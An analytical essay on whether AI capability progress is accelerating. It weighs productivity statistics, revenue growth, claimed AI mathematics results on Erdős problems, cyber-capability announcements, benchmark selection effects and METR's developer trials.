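A first step is to compare how many firms use AI with how much they spend on it. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share of US firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, while Anthropic's revenue run rate roughly quintupled. A rush of new American adopters can't easily explain that growth. Existing users probably spent much more, or moved to Anthropic from its competitors. However, the adoption survey gives a small shop the same weight as a bank, so a few very large new customers could also have contributed.

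Retention and spending per user help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose 100 customers pay $10 each, and a year later revenue has tripled to $3,000. If 300 customers now pay $10 each, the product has spread. If the original 100 have all stayed and pay $30 each, they are finding more uses for it, or each use has become more expensive. Only the spending of a fixed group of customers shows the difference. Anthropic's count of customers who pay at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, about as fast as quarterly revenue, but it doesn't separate new customers from existing ones whose spending rose to that level.

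More spending by the same people still doesn't prove greater ability, since an agent may just use more tokens. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by first giving a new model to a random half of their customers at the old price. Both halves would experience the same season, advertising and general enthusiasm for AI, so a difference in their spending would come from the model. Non-coding users of Claude's business version would be an informative group to test because they spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo, and have plenty of room to spend more.

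The tasks that people delegate provide the most direct evidence. A developer could record how long each task would take a person, whether the agent finished it, and whether the customer accepted the result without correcting it. The comparison must be between tasks of the same kind, because people delegate harder work as models improve. If customers begin to delegate day-long jobs that they used to split into pieces, and accept the results as often as before, wider adoption alone no longer explains the growth.

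## Productivity statistics

If businesses hand day-long jobs to AI agents and accept the results, they should produce more for every hour their staff work. National productivity statistics measure output per hour worked across the whole economy, and economists have cited them both for and against an AI take-off. The figures are noisy and repeatedly revised, so a change in technology takes years to show up in them.

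Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) by dividing an index of real output (output adjusted for price changes) by an index of hours worked. The headline figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP). It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, so it doesn't capture time that AI saves in public schools or nonprofit hospitals.

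People also produce more per hour when they have more equipment, even if the technology is the same. Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for this by dividing output by a combination of labor and capital. The two measures fit together roughly like this:

growth in output per hour = effect of more capital per hour + effect of workforce composition + TFP growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output per hour grew by 2.2% in 2025. Capital contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in workers' age, education and sex 0.4, and total factor productivity (TFP) 0.8, down from 1.5 in 2024. The contributions don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding. TFP is the growth that the measured inputs don't account for. Economists often treat it as a measure of technology, but it also rises when factories run closer to full capacity, and it includes any errors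 in the other figures.

### From a better model to a national figure

A better model affects productivity statistics only after people adopt it, reorganize their work around it and produce more of something that statisticians count. Suppose people who use AI work 40% of all hours, AI saves them 5% of their time, and their employers turn half of the saved time into extra output. National output per hour then rises by 1% (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5). If this takes two years, AI adds half a percentage point to productivity growth in each year and nothing afterwards, although it remains just as useful. A new model that raised the time saving to 7% would add a one-time 0.4%, spread over however long firms took to adopt it.

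Reorganizing around AI can offset its productivity gains for a while. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, told Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, that firms fall into three groups. Some have many people working out how to use AI but few results so far, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not used it much. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that 10% produced 10% more per hour while another 20% of firms produced 3% less, the national gain would be only 0.4%, assuming firms of equal size.

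Statisticians may also miss part of the gain. They usually calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, which works badly when products are new or improve quickly. RAND points out that GDP largely overlooks the benefit of free services such as chatbots, and that missed quality improvements make inflation look too high and output growth too low. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the recent rise in software prices may partly reflect added AI features. If statisticians count that part of the rise as inflation, real output leaves out the improvement.

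But mismeasurement can hide an acceleration in productivity only if the error is growing, as with capability scores. Some people blamed mismeasurement for the US productivity slowdown after 2005, but *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown (Digest Summary)* (Rossi, 2017) summarizes evidence that the slowdown was real.

### Seventy quarters

The agencies report quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much output would grow in a year if every quarter grew at that pace. This magnifies small errors. If the estimate of one quarter's output is 0.25% too high, that quarter's growth rate will be about a percentage point too high and the next quarter's about a percentage point too low.

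An analyst who knows the old rate of growth, and compares it with the average since a date fixed in advance, needs this many quarters to detect a change:

quarters = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of quarterly growth and d is the change in the trend. The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. If s is 3 percentage points and d is 1 point, the analyst needs about 70 quarters of data, or more than 17 years.

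Recent US data vary less. The 11 quarterly rates from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026 have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which cuts the wait to 18 quarters, or four and a half years. But 11 quarters are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the true value could easily be from 1.0 to 2.6 points, which would mean a wait of 8 to 53 quarters. The period also contains no recession. Trading Economics' *United States Nonfarm Productivity QoQ* lists quarterly rates from −11.7% to 20.9% since 1947.

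| Standard deviation | Rise in trend | Old rate | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 point | Known | 70 |
| 1.5 points | 1 point | Known | 18 |
| 1.5 points | 1 point | Estimated from 48 quarters | 28 |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 points | Known | 70 |
| 3 points | 1 point | Estimated from 48 quarters | Never enough |

The 48 quarters cover the business cycle from late 2007 to late 2019, when productivity grew by 1.5% a year. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate of that rate has a standard error above 0.4 points. New data can't reduce that error, so power would never exceed 64%.

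Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, 0.7 points faster than in the previous cycle. That difference is about 1.9 standard errors if the standard deviation is 1.5 points and about 1.0 if it is 3. The pandemic caused very large swings, so 1.5 points is probably too low for this period. Nearly seven years of data therefore leave some doubt about whether the trend has changed, let alone whether AI changed it.

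### The slowdown of the 1970s and the recovery of the 1990s

US productivity growth is usually said to have slowed after 1973, sped up in 1995 and slowed again in 2005, and Rossi gives the same dates. These dates look much clearer now than they did then. William Nordhaus published a paper called *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* in 1972, before the usual start date, and Edward Denison's book trying to explain the slowdown came out in 1979. Rogelberg (2026) puts growth at 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% afterwards. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a drop that large takes about 22 quarters to detect, so it would have become detectable some time in 1979.

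The slowdown in productivity growth was puzzling because it coincided with the spread of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as the Solow paradox. Computers were still a small share of business capital, so even a very good return on them would have added little to national growth.

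When growth did pick up, the published data were slow to show it. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, argued that the official figures, still sluggish at the time, were missing productivity gains. In October 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, began to count business purchases of software as investment, which raised measured growth for earlier years too. Anyone who tests today's series for a break in 1995 is using information that Greenspan didn't have. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive keeps earlier versions of the data, so an analyst can rerun the test on the figures available at the time.

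Economists disagreed about the acceleration even after they had the data. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that it came mostly from the making of computers and other durable goods, plus an ordinary boom. In 2001, Bruce Hansen tested more than 600 months of data on durable-goods manufacturing. He found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996 and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s, but he did not find a break in that sector at the time of the well-known 1973 slowdown.

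James Kahn and Robert Rich looked for a faster method in their 2007 paper *Tracking the New Economy*. In standard growth theory, consumption and hourly pay eventually grow in line with productivity, so they provide extra evidence about the same trend. Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone could not establish either break, while the combined series showed both. They estimated that their method would have detected the 1990s change within two years. Such a large improvement is plausible, because averaging three series with equally large and independent errors would cut the 70 quarters to about 24.

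Real hourly pay, one of those extra series, currently gives little support for an acceleration. It rose by only 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while productivity rose by 2.1%. Workers' share of output was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Either the productivity trend has risen less than it seems, or the link between pay and productivity has weakened. AI could itself weaken that link if more of the gains go to the owners of software and data centers, and the 1990s method would then work badly for detecting an acceleration caused by AI.

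### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation for such delays in their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain people, clean up data and redesign procedures. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly don't record it as one, so they include the hours worked but not what those hours produce. When the investment later pays off, output seems to rise without any new input.

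In the example below, a group of firms works the same number of hours every year, enough to produce 100 units. A new technology arrives in year 1, and the firms divert some of their work to adapting to it. Each unit of work they divert raises annual output by 0.3 units from the next year on.

| Year | Unrecorded investment | Payoff from earlier investment | Measured output | Measured growth | Growth if the accounts included the investment |
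|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98 | −2.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 96.6 | −1.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 97.8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 101 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.6 | 103.6 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 103.6 | 0% | 0% |

Measured output dips and then climbs past its starting point, which gives the J shape. Measured growth is fastest in year 4, three years after the technology arrived, and much of it comes from firms spending less time on adaptation. The technology does not improve after year 1, so a surge in productivity is poor evidence of when a technology got better. A sudden improvement in AI could even lower measured growth at first, if it prompted firms to reorganize again.

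Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment around computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The J-curve is hard to test against recent data because it fits almost any result. Weak growth can mean that firms are still investing, and strong growth can mean that their investment has begun to raise output. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) reports that Syverson gave a similar explanation for weak growth in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Testing the J-curve would require measuring the hours that firms spend on adaptation and checking whether the firms that spent most gained most later.

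### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates productivity from output data in the GDP accounts and hours data that come mainly from a survey of employers. It revises productivity when either set of data changes. The table gives growth from the previous quarter at an annual rate.

| Quarter | First figure | Figures in between | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
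| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% | 1.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | | 3.6% |

The 4.9% comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' January release and the 2.8% from its March release. Less than three weeks after the March release, the bureau cut the 2.8% by one point, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported. Quartz (2026) covered the June cut to 0.3%, which the August release reversed. Across the four quarters with revisions, the first figure differs from the current one by 0.8 points on average. The errors partly cancel, so the average growth rate over those quarters has moved only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

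The bureau now estimates annual productivity growth at 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, and at 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The GDP revision behind the latest figures raised 2025 growth by 0.2 percentage points in the nonfarm business sector but cut it by 0.8 points, from 2.9% to 2.1%, for nonfinancial corporations, which make up a large part of the same economy. The bureau is due to revise the third-quarter figure on December 8.

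### Who credits AI

Commentators began to credit AI before most of these revisions. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the initial 4.9% figure to heavy business investment in AI. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI take-off was finally visible. According to Fortune (2026), the government had just cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept expanding, so fewer workers than previously thought were producing the output. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's estimate of about 2.7% productivity growth for 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average.

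The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3%. The missing 403,000 jobs were about 0.25% of the roughly 160 million on US payrolls, so the revision could add at most a quarter of a point to a year's productivity growth. Brynjolfsson's argument also relied on GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. The bureau now puts that quarter's growth in nonfarm business output, a somewhat different measure, at 1.0%.

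Other readings are more cautious. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) sees an "emerging structural shift" in two years of rising output with almost flat hours, and lists better allocation of workers as a possible cause alongside efficiency gains. Furman guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.1 points a year, which is far too little to detect in quarterly data. Managers are more definite. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that they increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity on earnings calls, though the effect in national data is unclear. Managers also have an interest in telling shareholders that their spending on expensive software was justified.

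### Hiring, capital and the business cycle

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the most detailed case against an AI effect. It starts with the optimists' comparison of productivity growth of 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 with 2.4% a year since 2022. The second figure depends heavily on the starting year. In the March data, productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022 and then rose by 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.2% in the next three years. Growth averages 2.4% a year from the 2022 level but only 1.4% from the 2021 level.

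Philip Luck attributes the rise in productivity to the end of labor hoarding, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business site that summarized his analysis. Many firms kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic. As they stopped replacing people who left, output per hour rose without any new technology. Luck compared industries and found that pandemic hoarding helped predict later productivity gains, while none of six measures of AI adoption was a statistically significant predictor. This is good evidence for hoarding but weaker evidence against AI, because a small effect and a rough measure of adoption would also produce an insignificant result. If Luck is right, productivity growth should fall back once firms have shed their surplus staff. Annual growth did slow from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, but that change is well within the noise.

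Slow hiring also raises the amount of capital per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that capital grew by 2.7% in both 2023 and 2024, while growth in hours fell from about 1% to zero. Capital accounts for roughly 40% of inputs, so the stall in hours alone added about 0.4 points to labor productivity growth, without a surge in investment. But Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that too little hiring may also be holding productivity back. This could happen if fewer people move to jobs that suit them better.

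The third explanation is the business cycle. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the gain to investment and to heavier use of existing equipment and labor. According to Huxiu, the San Francisco Fed's version of TFP that removes the effect of heavier use rose by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity rose by about 2.5%. In July, before the upward revisions to the first half of the year, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that TFP growth in 2026 was negative.

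Part of the growth could come from building AI rather than using it, an objection that The Decoder raises against Brynjolfsson. Building data centers adds to output, and the centers need few staff once they open. Furman likewise thinks AI still affects the US economy mainly through demand.

The strongest evidence against a large AI effect is timing. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far and that the pickup mostly predates generative AI. The best recent year for productivity growth was 2024, when few firms used AI. The Census Bureau's early figures, adjusted upward for the narrower question and for firm size, suggest that firms using AI then employed perhaps 15% of workers. For those firms to lift national productivity growth from 1.5% to 3.2% on their own, they would have had to raise output per hour by about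 11% in a single year. AI may well have helped a little, but it can't plausibly explain most of the increase.

The dispute affects public budgets. Huxiu reports that the Congressional Budget Office first included AI gains in its forecasts in February 2026, and that each 0.1-point change in annual productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026) recalls that Kevin Warsh, before becoming Federal Reserve chair, argued that AI could become a powerful force against inflation. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) recommends looking for early indicators in businesses as well as in the data, because transformations take time.

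### What a new figure can show about capability

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that AI has or hasn't raised the productivity trend from 2.2% to 2.7%. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the trend, growth of 3.6%, as in the latest quarter, is about 1.3 times as likely if the trend has risen. That should raise the analyst's probability of a higher trend from 50% to 56%. Growth of 1.4% should instead lower it to 44%. Both changes are too small to deserve much attention, and the next data revision could undo either.

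Productivity data are more useful for ruling out very large effects. The average for the past four quarters, 2.1%, has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so an underlying rate above 3.6% is unlikely. If AI were already adding five points a year to measured output per hour, the statistics would almost certainly show it. The data therefore limit estimates of AI's effect on the economy so far, but not of what the models can do, because firms may not yet have adopted them or may still be paying the costs of reorganization. A long run of strong growth would be good evidence that some technology had become valuable, though firms would probably have started using it years before.

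The same four quarters cover almost exactly the period in which METR thinks Anthropic's pace of progress doubled. Productivity grew 2.7% in the year before those quarters and 2.1% during them. The standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so neither this slowdown nor a speed-up of the same size would be evidence for or against METR's estimate.

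## Checking an announced leap

National statistics take years to reflect a better model, but its developer can announce a leap on the day of release. The announcement usually covers one system and a few striking results, which is too little data for a break test. Someone who wants to check it needs to know:

- what the previous best system does under the same conditions
- how many attempts the developer made
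- who chose the examples
- how much people helped
- whether an outsider can verify the result

### Problems that someone had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website as open or solved. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney found that ChatGPT could locate a published solution to a problem listed as open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and OpenAI's Mark Sellke then used it to find solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11.

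The claim became stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* says that Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", and that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then called them "previously unsolved". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers echoed Weil. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

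Sawhney and Sellke later explained in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the site calls a problem "open" if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. GPT-5 had therefore beaten people at searching the literature, which is useful but is a different ability from proving something new.

A correct proof can also turn out to be old, so somebody still has to search for earlier ones even if a computer has checked that it is correct. On Christmas morning 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted what looked like the first solution to an Erdős problem that an AI had produced on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* relates that within hours another user found a 1977 solution by Erdős. Barreto and a friend succeeded with a different problem in January. *Notes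 on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions that another problem from that period was identical to a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test.

### The unit distance proof

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

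This claim held up much better. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had asked them to write it, but that matters little because anyone with the right training can check the argument. The mathematicians report that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then used an AI coding tool to improve the writing.

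OpenAI had tried the model on a "collection" of Erdős problems but didn't say how many. After checking the proof, it tested how often the model could solve this problem and found that it succeeded about half the time at the largest budget, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. The success was therefore not a fluke, but outsiders still didn't know how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, pointed out that the result also doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

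The gap to the previous best system was smaller than the announcement suggested. Soon afterwards, a postdoctoral researcher got GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. A small hint can be worth a lot, however. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty roughly as

difficulty = 2^k + t

where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert find the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible hints to try. In this case, one valuable hint was simply to look for a counterexample, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture. GPT-5.5's result is therefore weaker than an unaided proof, but it suggests that the new model had not leapt far ahead.

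Gowers guessed the necessary hints were fairly short. Wood thought the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. So the problem was probably easier than you would expect of one that stayed open for 80 years.

### Mythos Preview and the money spent on searching

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. It gave the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so most outsiders could not test the claim. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who objected that the test conditions and the role of people were unclear.

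In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But, as the journalist Quinn reported, the institute's tests could not establish whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index similar to the ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal because early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

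Even scores on the same test may be based on different numbers of attempts. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index give a model one attempt per task, but OpenAI counts a task in one of its hacking tests as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt would score 10% with one attempt and 72% with 12.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, so part of the increase may reflect more searching. The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline. If spending on the search tripled, Mythos Preview would need to find only 1.2 times as many flaws per dollar as earlier searches did to explain the increase.

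Mythos Preview's reports to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. It may also mean that few flaws were left to find. Epoch AI does credit Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save people a lot of checking.

Anthropic's own test comes closer to a fair comparison. Models must find a flaw and exploit it, at minimum by causing a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. That is a real gain, but the test measures finding and exploiting flaws together. To measure only the ability to find flaws, testers could give both models the same code and budget, then have experts check the reported flaws without knowing which model found them.

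### Every model on the same problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) applied this approach to mathematics. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and a computer checked every proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

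A score of 2 against 0 is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models solved two of the conjectures, the newer model would solve both about a quarter of the time. The repeat attempts are more convincing because Astra solved the same two conjectures in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300, while the four other models had failed in all eight of theirs. The agent's setup varied in the repeats, but Astra could clearly do something on these problems that the others could not.

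Adamczewski and Bloom also reported the failures. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. The successful proofs alone would not have shown that Astra solved a couple of problems reliably and most of them not at all.

### Why a first is weak evidence about pace

The unit distance proof is strong evidence that AI crossed a threshold, because a valid proof of a new result can't come from a scoring error or a lucky guess. But a steadily improving system also crosses thresholds, and each one produces a "first". Understanding AI accordingly called the proof impressive but not a radical break from the earlier trajectory.

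Suppose AI solves an average of one famous problem a year at the old pace and two a year if the pace has doubled. If successes occur at random times, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63% at the old pace and 86% at the doubled pace. Someone who initially thought the two paces equally likely should therefore raise the probability of a doubled pace from 50% to only 58% after a year with at least one success.

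How soon AI achieves a first also depends on the type of problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model applied known tools from algebraic number theory to geometry and did not invent anything fundamentally new. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that AI companies work through whole lists of problems, whereas a person studies a few in depth. A list of 600 problems is likely to include a few that suit AI unusually well, and AI will solve those first.

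Estimating the pace requires a set of problems chosen in advance and the date on which AI solves each one. In April 2026, Bloom listed the unit distance problem among the ten best Erdős problems and expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month. Because the list came before the solution, solving this problem is better evidence of a surprise than solving one picked afterwards would be, but one success is too few to estimate a rate.

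Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but that it crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became frightening. Crossing a threshold can justify immediate precautions even if progress has not sped up. Software companies have to fix flaws sooner once a model can exploit them, however gradually that ability developed.

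### The best of many

Developers and hobbyists have little reason to announce failures. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) put AI's true success rate on Erdős problems at only 1% or 2% in January 2026. If each problem has a 1% chance of being solved, a team that tries 50 has a 39% chance of at least one success, while a team that tries 700 can expect seven, even if its model is no better. Google DeepMind tried 700 and, to its credit, published that number along with its four new solutions.

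Selection also inflates test scores, much as frequent releases can inflate a frontier series. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good variants of a model, and each variant's score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 scores will be, on average, 3.7 points above the variants' true score. On a trend of 15 points a year, that error would look like three months of progress.

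Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In the example above, the best of 27 variants would score about 4 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes this error. If the variants really differ, picking the best is sensible, and it will keep part of its lead in the new test. The apparent leap comes only when a developer starts picking the best variant or starts testing many more of them, because a constant error doesn't change the slope.

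Commercial incentives make such choices more likely. A famous proof brings a company customers, investors and recruits, and Quanta Magazine describes the solved Erdős problems as a series of publicity coups for technology companies. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability, even if the warning is sincere and restricting the model costs the company sales. Critics and commentators can gain attention by overstating or dismissing a result too. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had raised the alarm about Mythos Preview within days, later put the chance that its hacking abilities had been exaggerated at 50%, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

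These incentives affect which results people publish and how they describe them, but not whether a proof is valid. They are a reason to ask how many attempts the result took and how older models compare, and they matter less once that information is public.

### GPT-5 and the wrong baseline

Hype can also make ordinary progress look like failure. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, while it was seeking new funding, according to *The march of AI* (2025). Field (2025) writes in *GPT-5 failed the hype test* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a picture of the Death Star the night before and compared the model to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen. The reaction was largely disappointment. Calcalist quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who found the improvements much more marginal than expected.

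METR's measurements gave little reason to think progress had slowed. *tdko's Shortform* lists 50% time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came a little under four months after o3. If horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's level, GPT-5's would have been about 2 hours 13 minutes, very close to what METR measured. Doubling every four months would have given nearly 3 hours.

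METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend" in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. This fits the calculation if o3 was already above the long-run line, since a model that improves on o3 at the long-run rate stays above that line. On other tests, Wildeford's *GPT-5* found the gain on research-level mathematics in line with the trend, but GPT-5 did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

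GPT-5's name invited a comparison with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4, which had come out about 33 months after GPT-3, so horizons doubled roughly every six months in both periods. Users noticed a smaller improvement partly because they compared GPT-5 with the better models OpenAI had released since GPT-4, including o3.

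tdko notes that GPT-5 reached an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, well below an ambitious curve from AI 2027 that forecast four hours by the end of 2025. That was a good reason to doubt the forecast. Greenblatt also came to consider full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely. Missing a forecast of acceleration is evidence against acceleration, but it doesn't show that progress slowed. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that confusing the two could give people a false sense of security.

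## What practitioners report and how much weight it deserves

GPT-5's early users were a poor guide to the trend, but people who work with AI every day learn things that tests miss. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

How much weight a report deserves depends on what it is about. An engineer who reports that an agent fixed a difficult bug overnight is describing something they saw, and other people can often check the fix. An engineer who reports working twice as fast is comparing the past month with a guess about how it would have gone without AI. An engineer who reports that the whole field has sped up is comparing two rates of progress, but usually hasn't measured the earlier one and has seen mostly one company's models. A story about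 an overnight fix is good evidence that the agent can fix that kind of bug, but not that progress has accelerated, though readers often treat it that way.

### A trial that contradicted its participants

The best evidence on whether people can judge their own speed comes from a randomized trial that METR ran with the AI tools of early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to make them more productive. Even after the trial, they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

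Doing the work didn't correct the developers' belief, probably because each did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The measured slowdown is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. The error of about 40 percentage points in the developers' estimates is still relevant, but it comes from only 16 people. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

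METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but considers these data very weak evidence of how much faster.

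The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take a person 20 hours but AI only 2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

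Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. AI would cut four of them to half an hour and the other six to 1 hour 54 minutes. Across all ten, AI would save a third of the time. If the developer submits only the six that AI barely speeds up, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

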